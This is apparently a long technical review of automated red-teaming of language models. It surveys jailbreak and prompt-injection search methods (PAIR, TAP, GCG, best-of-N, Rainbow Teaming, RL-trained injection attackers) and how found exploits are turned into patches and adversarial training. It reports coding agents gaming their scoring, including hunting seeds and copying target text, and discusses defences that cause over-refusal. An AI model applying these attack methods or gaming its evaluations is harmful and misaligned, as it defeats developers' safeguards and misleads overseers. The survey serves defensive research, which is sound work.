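|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 to 10, each | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | – |

Without the check, the same tree would send 340 queries.

With the same 150 queries, each with a 0.5% chance of success, best-of-N succeeds 1 − 0.995^150 = 53% of the time. If revision raises the chance per query in equal steps from 0.5% in round 1 to 1.4% in round 10, tree search succeeds 80% of the time. But if the evaluator gives its best scores to a pretext that never quite works on this target, and every prompt from round 5 on uses it, then only the first 30 queries have any chance, and tree search succeeds 14% of the time. Tree search beats best-of-N only if the scores of failed attempts help to predict which revisions will work.

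The comparison also depends on whether one counts queries to the target or all model calls. The tree makes 300 calls to write drafts, 300 to check them, 150 to the target and 150 to score the answers, or 900 in all. Best-of-N makes only two calls per attempt, one to the target and one to score the answer, so 900 calls allow 450 attempts and give a 90% chance of success. An attacker worried about having its account blocked should count queries, and would choose the tree in the favourable case. A developer testing its own model pays for the computing used by every call, and may do better with best-of-N.

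### Keeping a population of attacks

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general loop in which the program picks high-scoring candidates as parents, alters or combines them to make new ones, and keeps the best of the old and new. The search needs a score for each candidate but no gradient.

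*AutoDAN* (2023) used a genetic algorithm of this type to produce jailbreaks that read as ordinary text. It needs white-box access to score its candidates, and the search takes considerable computing time. It also did poorly on Llama 2 with a robust system prompt. *AutoDAN* compares this to a vanishing gradient, because if every candidate scores about equally badly, the scores give no basis for selecting among them.

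An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with relatives of the current best candidate. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) prevented this by storing prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt per cell. In each iteration, the program takes a random prompt from the grid and picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are weak. A mutator model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and style. If the result shares too much wording with its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The program then keeps the more effective prompt in the cell.

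The judge compares answers instead of scoring them on a fixed scale, because a scale can't separate two prompts that both have the top score. It votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped, because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each working prompt against the Llama models took roughly 22 queries, not counting those used to fill the grid initially. A version that wrote each prompt from scratch did worse, as did one that revised prompts only within their own cell, so an attack from one category was evidently a useful starting point for another.

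Rainbow Teaming adapts an older algorithm, MAP-Elites, for which *RainbowPlus* (2025) gives pseudocode. MAP-Elites generates a variant and then determines which cell it belongs to. Samvelyan and colleagues instead choose the cell first and ask the mutator to write a prompt for it, which avoids relying on an inaccurate classifier. But a prompt can then end up in the role-play column without being a role-play, so a full grid doesn't prove that there are 100 different attacks.

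Soares (2025), in *Reward-based Multi-turn LLM Jailbreak*, extended this line of work to conversations of several messages, for an Amazon contest on the security of AI-written code. His program tries several variants at a time, takes the highest-scoring one, and adds it to the archive only if it differs enough from the prompts already there.

### Following the gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs white-box access. The program adds a short suffix to a request and chooses a fixed text that it wants the model to produce. In the notation of *Claudini* (2026), a study of how coding agents can improve such attacks, it then tries to minimise the loss

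L(x) = −Σ log p(t_i | T(x), t_1, …, t_(i−1)), summed over i from 1 to T

where x is the suffix, T(x) is the full input that contains it, and t_1 to t_T are the tokens of the wanted text. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce that text. At each step, the gradient gives an estimate of which token swaps would reduce the loss. The program tests a batch of these swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

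Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 queries per request. This took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, while PAIR took 34 seconds. The attacker runs the GCG queries on its own copy of the model, so no one can limit or notice them.

GCG's suffixes usually look like random characters, which makes them easy to filter. Chao and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds very improbable. It cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The test replayed existing attacks, and a new search that also penalised improbable text might have done better.

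Early success rates for GCG call for some caution. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the original rule, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and misses harmful answers that contain a listed phrase. Chao and colleagues found that it wrongly counted 23% of harmless replies as successful attacks. Published success rates for GCG on the same Llama 2 model range from 54% in Mehrotra and colleagues' comparison to 2% in Chao and colleagues', which used different requests and a different judge.

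### Training the attacker

PAIR, TAP and GCG start from scratch on every request. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so what it learns from one case carries over to the next. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write prompt injections against a fixed defence to which it had only black-box access.

For each training case the attacker writes 15 injections, and each earns a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), gives each injection an advantage:

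A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of the 15 succeeds, its advantage is 3.74 and that of each failure is −0.27. If all 15 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is the usual outcome against a strong defence. At a success rate of 1%, all 15 fail in 0.99^15 ≈ 86% of groups.

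The rare successes also narrow the attacker's search. The attacker copies whatever wording happened to work, so its injections become nearly identical and it stops exploring before finding a method that works broadly. Yin and colleagues call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. They added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below a threshold, and made the bonus larger while successes were rare. They also multiplied the advantage of rare successes by up to five.

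They tested the attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that its developers had hardened against prompt injection. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of attempts. Adding only the extra weight on successes raised the rate to 9%, adding only the entropy bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. Ten attempts were enough in nearly every case. PAIR reached 16% and TAP 11%. Those two also used the small Qwen model as their attacker, and TAP searched a smaller tree than the one Mehrotra and colleagues used, so a stronger attacker might have narrowed the gap.

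PISmith uses 15,000 queries in training before its first real attack. It then sends ten injections per case, while TAP needs 48.3 queries and PAIR 43.8. Over the 1,700 test cases, PISmith used 32,000 queries in total, TAP 82,110 and PAIR 74,460. PISmith uses fewer queries than TAP once there are more than about 390 cases, which is 15,000 / (48.3 − 10). Below that, TAP uses fewer, though its success rate here was much lower.

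Narrow training limits how well an attacker works in new settings. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, PISmith succeeded in 24% of attempts against GPT-5-nano after training on office tasks alone. Adding training tasks from a second benchmark raised this to 52%. The defence PISmith faced also stayed fixed, whereas the defenders that Wallace and colleagues trained alongside GPT-Red kept changing.

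### Letting agents write the search algorithm

More than 30 published attacks build on GCG, and in *Claudini* coding agents tried to improve on them. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 existing attack programs, their results, and a script that scored any new program under a fixed compute limit. It read the results, wrote a variant and ran it, repeating this about 100 times per run.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its attacks on a single harmful request, with 10^15 arithmetic operations per trial. The final test allowed 3 × 10^17 operations per attack and used 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 48% of them past the classifier, and the best variants from two separate runs got 75% and 80%. *Claudini* picked each run's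 winner by its result on those same 40 requests, so luck probably helped a little, and the two runs differ by only two requests. The better variant's lead of 13 requests over the best existing method is much harder to explain by luck.

The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger relative of the model that PISmith attacked. The agent developed its programs only on three unrelated models, where the task was to make the models produce random strings of tokens, which have no meaning to exploit. With 10^18 operations per attack, the best program made Meta-SecAlign-70B output the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases. The strongest older method succeeded in 82%, even with automatically tuned settings.

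Both agents did much worse without the library. Claude's best loss on the random-string task was 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, compared with 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5's best loss was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Both agents still had internet access, and Claude found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. Even with the library, most of the progress came from combining and tuning older methods. The few original ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing tokens at random after a long stretch without improvement. *Claudini* suggests that its set-up, which let agents test only complete attack runs, may have discouraged more original work, and it treats the results as a lower bound.

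The agents also cheated in their search for better attacks. After about 95 variants in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for favorable random seeds and starting each trial from the previous best answer. Its training loss fell sharply, but the gains didn't carry over to the held-out test. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a way to copy the target text into the starting input. This shortcut scored very well on the practice task but did worse than the tuned older methods on Meta-SecAlign. Anyone who lets an agent design attacks therefore needs test cases that the agent can't see.

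*Claudini* concludes that a defence can't credibly be called robust if it fails against this kind of search. That is a reasonable standard for developers, who can supply the gradients. Every attack in the study needed gradients, so the results are much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do with only the model's replies.

### When all the exploits look alike

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to stop exploring once one method works. The question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained, for example, settled on the word "invisible". PAIR shows the same tendency without any training, with the role-play instruction accounting for 82 of its 88 successes on Vicuna. In *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that PAIR and TAP overfit in this way whenever one type of strategy scores well. To prevent this, they have a defender model look for flaws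 in each strategy, so that the attacker must also find strategies that survive a specific defence.

An attacker that collapses onto one kind of exploit can mislead the defender. If nine in ten of its exploits are role-plays, a patch against role-play will sharply lower its success rate without fixing any other weakness.

PISmith's entropy bonus protects against only one form of collapse. In the main experiments, Yin and colleagues told the attacker to present its instruction as a recent update to the facts. The attacker could vary every word and still use the same pretext each time, and the benchmark results wouldn't reveal this.

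A novelty reward pays the attacker for being different from its earlier successes. One simple version is

reward = s × (1 + λd)

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the distance to the most similar stored exploit on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much novelty is worth. Multiplying by s means that the attacker earns nothing for original nonsense. Take λ = 0.5, a familiar attack that works 60% of the time with d = 0, and a new one that works 45% of the time with d = 0.8. Their expected rewards are 0.60 and 0.63, so the attacker now prefers the new one. As the store fills with attacks of the new type, d shrinks and the advantage disappears.

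The weak point is the distance measure. If it compares wording, the attacker can earn the bonus by paraphrasing. An archive like Rainbow Teaming's avoids this by defining the categories in advance, but it has no place for a type of attack that nobody thought of. Adding goals such as stealth doesn't help much either. Dong and colleagues note that a search can find many trade-offs between goals without finding attacks that behave differently.

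For a defender, two exploits are the same if one patch stops both, but no one can test this before the patch exists. Until then, a builder can approximate it:

1. Drop exploits that rarely work again with a new password or session.
2. Merge near-copies by comparing their text.
3. Have a person or a model group the rest by how they get past the defence, and check a sample of the groups by hand.

The number of groups alone can make a lopsided collection look more diverse than it is. A better summary is the effective number of groups, 1/Σs_i², where s_i is the share of exploits in group i. A collection of 90 role-plays and ten other exploits, each of a different type, has 11 groups but an effective number of only 1.2.

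The same counts help to decide when to stop searching. Under the Good–Turing estimate from statistics, the chance that the next exploit belongs to a new group is roughly the number of groups seen only once divided by the total number of exploits. In this example it is 10/100, or 10%, so the search isn't finished. A low figure would mean only that this attacker is unlikely to find a new group with its next exploit, since an attacker that searches differently might find one immediately.

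### Matching the method to access and budget

A builder who already has a collection of attacks can start by using a bandit algorithm to choose among them. It spreads its early attempts over all the options and then shifts towards those that have worked. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested this on 15 target models. Even with the 60 most effective jailbreaks removed and only the ten worst left, three bandit algorithms reached a success rate of about 50%, compared with about 20% for choosing at random. Favouring attacks that have worked also encourages the attacker to collapse into repeating a few of them, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for a method that looks for new types of attack.

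The budgets in the table are rough guides based on the published runs.

| Access to the target | Budget | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Up to about 100 queries per request | PAIR, or TAP if scores of failed attempts are informative | Settles on one pretext |
| Replies only | Hundreds or thousands of cheap queries per request | Best-of-N, from the strongest known prompt | Finds exploits that often fail when repeated |
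| Replies only | About 2,000 queries in all, with variety as the aim | Archive search such as Rainbow Teaming | Covers only the categories someone listed |
| Replies only | Tens of thousands of queries, several hundred cases and a fixed defence | Reinforcement learning, as in PISmith | Collapses easily, and may need retraining after a patch |
| Weights | Hours on one graphics processor per request | GCG or one of its descendants | Produces odd-looking text that filters can catch |
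| Weights | A computing cluster and a library of older attacks | Coding agents that design the search, as in *Claudini* | Agents game the score unless the final test is hidden |

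## Turning discovered exploits into patches

A search leaves the defender with a log of attacks that each worked at least once. Turning the log into a patch takes seven steps:

1. Confirm that each exploit works again.
2. Remove the duplicates.
3. Find the cause, meaning the weakness in the defence that lets the attack through.
4. Generate variants with the same cause, along with harmless requests that look like them.
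5. Write the patch.
6. Check that honest requests still work.
7. Accept the patch or reject it.

### From a log of attacks to a cause

Confirming an exploit also gives the defender a baseline for judging the patch. The exploits that Hughes and colleagues found with best-of-N worked again only about 20% of the time. If a defender sends each of these exploits to a patched system once, about 80% will fail even if the patch does nothing. The defender should first run each exploit several times against the unpatched defence, which also filters out false findings. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a talk summary on keeping a guard up to date, treats sorting out false findings as a separate problem once attack agents run continuously.

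This invented example shows the next two steps. Attackers find 200 successful attacks on a level like Gandalf's third, which withholds any reply containing the exact password. Of these, 120 work again when rerun, and merging near-copies leaves 40. In 30 of the 40, the model gives the password in an altered form, and in the other ten it describes the word without using it. Telling the model not to put hyphens between letters would stop a few of the 30. But all 40 succeed because the filter matches only the exact word, so a better patch is to have a model check replies, as at level 4.

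The defender needs to test whether a suspected feature is what makes an exploit work. If it is, removing the feature should make the exploit fail, and building it into a new attack should make that attack work. Anthropic traced part of its own guards' weakness to using separate classifiers for the user's message and the reply, which let attackers use harmless words as a code that neither classifier recognised alone. Anthropic replaced the two with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the message, and successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half.

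### A larger collection and a weaker defence

A defender might skip the second step and train on everything the attacker found. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection of exploits makes a better patch. They ran PISmith and a similar attacker, RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 simulated agent tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

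The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of the test tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%. Training on the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

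The test was small. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a main result of 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 that the team had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. In the other three combinations, the two copies differ by only one or two tasks. This is weak evidence that the larger collection did harm, but it clearly didn't bring the improvement one would expect from so many more attacks.

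He and colleagues think that many of the extra attacks were repeats. Both attackers had incentives to vary their attacks, but these were based on wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers therefore had a language model describe how each injection diverted the agent, and used the descriptions to list the recurring strategies for each attacker. They then scored how well each list explained the attacks of an unrelated method, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the main test model, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine checkpoints. A language model also did this grading, and nobody has compared its grades with human ones.

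Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward for strategies that aren't yet on the list:

extra reward = s × (1 − E)

where E is the score for how well the list explains the injection and s, as in the novelty reward of the previous section, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Novelty here depends on strategy instead of wording. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks brought the worst hijacking rate down to 20.0%, compared with 27.5% and 47.5% for the other two collections. It was the lowest rate in the other three combinations as well. But PIPETTE-Red also collected the most injections (8,299 on this model), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size.

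### Generating variants and harmless twins

Once the repeats are gone, the defender may have only one or two examples of each cause, which is too few to train a guard. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran an early test of whether a few examples can be enough. They took successful examples of six jailbreak methods and had a language model write imitations of each example for other harmful requests, until they had 1,000 variants per method. They then gave the variants and ordinary requests to five kinds of patch.

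After removing near-copies, the defender adds new ones so that every method has the same number of variants. Without this step, the mix would depend on the attacker, whose log contains mostly whatever the attacker found easiest.

The best patch was a guard that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on the variants. Given one example of each attack method, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and of altered versions, such as those using a different cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Text-matching rules written by a model also cut the success rate of new attacks using the same methods more than 15-fold, but they did much worse against altered versions. The guard let through 12% of attacks when trained without the variants and about 1.3% when trained with 1,000 per method.

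Peng and colleagues had prepared the altered versions in advance, so no attacker searched for ways around the finished patch. They also point out that someone has to notice the first successful attack. The approach therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than misuse where a single answer can do great damage. Anthropic lists rapid response among the safeguards under its ASL-3 deployment standard, alongside guards, monitoring and a bug bounty.

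A guard trained only on attack variants may learn to block anything that resembles them, so each variant needs a harmless counterpart. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that produces both from a single failure. The agent forms a hypothesis about why the request worked, then proposes further hypotheses that each differ from an earlier one by at most two changes. For each hypothesis, it writes 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless versions with the harmful part replaced. It checks how the target handles these requests before proposing more hypotheses. Ten iterations produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses for each type of failure.

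A3 also reserves about a tenth of the hypotheses for the final test, choosing those that differ most from the rest. If it split the requests at random, near-copies would end up in both the training and test sets, and a patch could pass by recognising them.

### Comparing kinds of patch

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Patch | Speed and cost | Breadth | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
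| Changed system prompt | Minutes to write, and slightly longer inputs afterwards | Depends on the target following it | Can change ordinary answers |
| Guard trained on variants | Hours or days, plus an extra check on every request | Known methods and close relatives | Blocks honest requests |
| Fine-tuning of the target | Slowest, since the whole model needs retesting, but adds little running cost | Potentially the widest | Lost abilities and over-refusal |
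| Stored library of attacks or defences | Minutes per new entry, plus a search on every request | Best for attacks that resemble an entry | A bad entry affects later requests |

*A3* compared a prompt patch with fine-tuning as ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The target still failed on 35% of the test requests with 20 examples in the prompt, but on only 5.3% after fine-tuning. The prompt patch is still useful as a stopgap until a slower patch is ready.

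Fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the exploit. In the A3 experiments, settings that suited one small model cut another's score on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the agent filled 85% of the second model's training mix with general material, leaving 15% for the repair. Sycophancy then fell by only a few percentage points.

The agents that He and colleagues trained show a similar cost. Before any patch, one model completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks. After learning to imitate correct behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 15. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its reward was

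(user's task completed) × (1 − attacker's task completed)

with each term either 0 or 1. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task earns zero, just like one that obeys the attacker, so the reward can't tell it which mistake it made. PIPETTE's own training method therefore also scores each word. It compares how likely the word is when the model has orders to ignore the injection with how likely it is under orders to obey. Trained this way on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, the model completed 40 of the 97 tasks.

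A guard leaves the target's abilities intact, but it can still stop the agent from doing its job. When it finds an injection in an email, it may discard the whole email, including the part the user needs. In tests by He and colleagues, a guard called PromptGuard faced injections that imitate the formatting of a chat. With the guard, 0.24% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 32% without it. That result would satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent, so the tests for a patch should include legitimate tasks whose data contains an attack.

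### A library outside the model

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoSafety, a system that keeps its defences in a separate model with a memory of past attacks. For each prompt, the system finds the two most similar attacks in memory. The defence model, which has only 3 billion parameters, reads them and writes a short safety text for that prompt. In Steer mode, the target model receives the text ahead of the prompt. In Guard mode, the system blocks the prompt if the text would probably make the target refuse.

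The target never changes, so a developer can use the same defence with another model or add new attacks to memory without retraining. Training the defence model took several rounds of reinforcement learning on 16 data-centre processors, against an attacker that was also learning. The defence model's rewards had to cover honest requests as well as attacks, or it could have written the same refusal text every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore added mathematics problems and rewarded the system when the target still solved them.

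Zhang and colleagues tested Steer mode with attacks that had worked on the undefended targets. These still succeeded 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.9% under the best earlier defence in the comparison. They then added prompts from the current attacks to the memory, without further training. For an attack method that was new to the system, this cut the success rate from 14.8% to 4.3% on a target with 4 billion parameters, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on one with 70 billion. Since the new entries came from the attacks under test, even the larger gain may reflect protection against attacks already in memory more than protection against new ones.

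Guard mode caught at least 98% of the attacks from the new method. It also let through all the mathematics problems and 99.5% of a set of exam questions. These pass rates are weak evidence about over-refusal, because neither set was designed to resemble attacks and the training problems came from the same mathematics collection. The model that scored attacks during training also judged the final results, so some of the improvement in Steer mode may come from learning what that judge accepts.

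### When models write the patches

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write patches without training the models. An attacking agent and a defending agent take turns, and both start each round with no memory of the previous ones. The defender's earlier work carries over only in the patched system, which the attacker then has to beat.

In one experiment, the defender maintained a guard's rules. The attacker rewrote harmful requests from *HarmBench* until one got through. The defender then studied the successful attack, added rules against it and tested them on harmless prompts. The guard stopped none of the attacks at first and 45% by the fourth round. The average number of turns the attacker needed rose from 1.5 to 11.1. Later versions of the guard also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, and false positives stayed low.

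However, more than half of the attacks in the fourth round still succeeded. Huang and colleagues also report that the guard stopped 99% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, an outside collection, up from 96% for the original guard. But the original guard had failed against every attack in the game, so JailbreakBench was too easy to show much improvement.

The same arrangement worked better on ordinary software. Huang and colleagues gave the agents a web application for pharmacies with ten known flaws, and after five rounds the defender's success rate was 90%. They counted a repair only if the attack failed and the application still worked. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated instead of competing, in up to 60% of cases the attack failed only because the defender had broken the application. RvB had no such cases, which Huang and colleagues credit to the attacker's precise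 reports. The higher success rate fits David C's comparison between repairs to ordinary software and to language models.

Agents can also choose the training method for a patch. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to repair ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, by further training. The best methods greatly reduced the failures and largely preserved general ability. But the proposed methods varied little. According to Anthropic, 98% of those for sycophancy used the same published technique. Anthropic had learned that Claude can cheat at such work by taking test answers from a remote server and selecting favourable results. It therefore had another Claude model check about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

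### Repairing a model that no longer refuses

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (November 2026) gave an agent a much larger repair to make, on a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, had 12 hours, one graphics processor and access to other OpenAI models. It could measure its progress on 338 development questions as often as it liked. Skye and Eam kept another 337 questions for a single test of the final version.

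The agent wrote example conversations, trained Gemma on them, studied the results and tried again. Each attempt started from the same damaged model, so any improvement had to come from better training data or settings rather than accumulated training. The selected version used 1,098 distinct conversations.

The score combined five goals, including avoiding harmful help, answering harmless questions and giving valid reasons for refusals. Skye and Eam also set limits that no score could override. One of them disqualified any version that refused harmless questions over five percentage points more often than the damaged model. A language model graded every answer three times, which gave these results on the held-out questions:

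| Measure | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Harmful help | 26 of 663 judgments | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Harmless questions refused | 8 of 348 judgments | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

The repaired model gave harmful help less often than Google's official release and had a much higher combined score. It still failed the acceptance check because it refused 7.2% of harmless questions, above the 5% limit. It had met that limit on the development questions, but it was chosen as the best of many attempts, which favours attempts that scored well partly by chance.

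The margin was small, though. The held-out set has only 116 harmless questions, so the excess amounts to two or three of them, and a test this small can't reliably distinguish 5% from 7%. The experiment shows that an agent can restore refusals to recognisably harmful requests. Because the questions were fixed in advance, it doesn't show that the repaired model would resist an attacker who searches for a way around those refusals.

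### Deciding whether to accept a patch

Wrongly refusing honest requests is a bigger problem than laboratory tests suggest, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and a new filter catches every attack but wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests. For every 10,000 requests, it blocks one attack and about 100 honest requests, so 99% of its alarms are false. The same filter would look excellent in a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 honest requests, where it would make only ten mistakes.

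In general, the number of honest requests blocked for each attack stopped is

f(1 − p) / (cp)

where p is the share of requests that are attacks, f is the share of honest requests that the filter blocks, and c is the share of attacks that it catches. If the filter in the example caught 90% of attacks, the figure would be 111. This is too many if the attackers are after a discount code, but it may be worth it if they want help with a biological weapon. The developer utility from the Gandalf experiment can express this choice, but only with a suitable weight. If every attack had succeeded before, this filter would still raise the score unless λ was above about 0.99.

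Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter that increased refusals by 0.38%. If this means percentage points, the filter would block about 38 honest requests per attack when there is one attack for every 10,000 honest requests. To block only one honest request per attack, a filter could wrongly block no more than 0.01% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test of about 30,000 honest requests with none blocked.

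A developer who can't reach such a low rate can send flagged requests to a slower check instead of blocking them. In the first example, if that check cleared 95% of the honest requests it received, about five honest requests would still be blocked for each attack.

Some honest requests are almost identical to attacks. Anthropic notes that security professionals testing a client's systems use many of the same techniques as criminals, and that the two differ in who is doing the work and with what permission. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5 to block high-risk work of this kind until the company had better ways to limit access to trusted users. No rewording of the filter would let the honest requests through while still blocking the attacks, because the requests don't contain the information that distinguishes them.

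The limits for a patch should be set before anyone sees the results. A3, for example, aimed for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on general ability tests. SecWest describes a similar rule for guards, in which a new version replaces the old one only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives within a set limit. Honest requests that the new version wrongly blocks go into the next round of training.

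An accepted patch also becomes part of the system that later patches modify. Dong and colleagues argue that the main task in such a system shifts from finding good changes to controlling which ones persist. The defender should record which exploit each patch was meant to stop, keep the patch removable where possible, and repeat the honest-request test on the whole system. Ten patches that each block a different 0.2% of honest requests will together block 2%, even though each would pass a 1% limit on its own.

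## Training attacker and defender models against each other

In the systems described so far, someone patches the defence after a search has finished. The attacker and defender can also learn in the same training run, each from the other's latest behaviour. The attacker then can't rely on one weakness for long, and the defender keeps receiving attacks that still work on it. Every paper on such a system reports a large fall in attack success. But when researchers removed the game from their own systems and kept everything else, much of the improvement often remained.

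### The game as an equation

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the game as

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

Here y_A is the attacker's prompt and y_D is the defender's reply. The policies π_A and π_D are the probabilities with which the attacker and defender produce any given text. A judge gives the exchange a score r between −1 and 1, where a negative score means a harmful reply, and E is the average over everything the two models might write. The defender tries to raise this average and the attacker tries to lower it. Suppose the attacker uses two prompts equally often, and the defender averages 0.8 on one and −0.4 on the other. The overall average is 0.2, and the attacker can lower it to −0.4 by sending only the second prompt.

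This is a zero-sum game, since one side gains exactly what the other loses. It is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt at equilibrium if a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt drew a negative score, the attacker could push the average below zero by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

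Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that this guarantee covers only the average. On a prompt the attacker never sends, a defender could give a harmful reply half the time and an excellent one the other half, and still average a score of zero. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt, so every reply it might give is safe. In both versions, a reply counts as safe if the judge rates it safe. Both groups accept that real training only approximates the equilibrium.

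### Choosing what to reward

A defender that refuses everything can also satisfy the first theorem. If refusal is the best possible reply to a harmful prompt, the attacker can keep sending harmful prompts, and neither side can improve on a score of zero. Training has the same flaw when it gives the defender only harmful requests and rewards every safe reply, because the defender can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

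To prevent this, Liu and colleagues start half of the games from a harmful request and half from a harmless one. The attacker rewrites both, disguising the harmful requests and making the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender gains one reward if its reply is harmless, and another if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. It loses the same amount for each failure. If each reward is worth 1, a defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, an average of 1. A defender that refuses only the harmful requests, and answers the rest harmlessly, averages 2.

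Some defences have made models refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, an earlier defence, on a small Llama model. It removed nearly all harmful answers, but the share of questions the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain harmful requests without an attacker. It still answered 99.6% of the XSTest questions, but only 49.6% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, down from 99.2%. The defender had apparently learned to refuse the wording whether or not the request was harmful.

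In AdvGame, the system described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), the attacker succeeds when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A separate check rejects the attacker's rewrite of a request if it changes the original meaning. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue against using the defender's reward with the sign reversed, because the attacker could then win easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. The defender would learn little about real attacks from this.

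An agent that ignores an injection may still abandon the user's task, so the attacker and defender can both fail at once. Wallace and colleagues therefore usually check separately whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the task.

### How training can go in circles

Even with good rewards, the two models may cycle through the same strategies without lasting progress. The table shows an invented game with the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, in which each new patch partly overwrites the older ones. Each entry is the defender's average reward, which is 1 if it stops every attack of that type, 0 if it stops half, and −1 if it stops none.

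| Latest patch | Role-play attack | Cipher attack | Translation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against role-play | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Against ciphers | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Against translation | −1 | 0 | 1 |

After the defender patches role-play, the attacker does best with ciphers. The defender patches those, and the attacker switches to translation. Once the defender has patched translation, role-play works every time, and the cycle starts again. Each patch scores a perfect 1 against the attack that prompted it, so replaying only the latest attack after each patch would show every patch succeeding.

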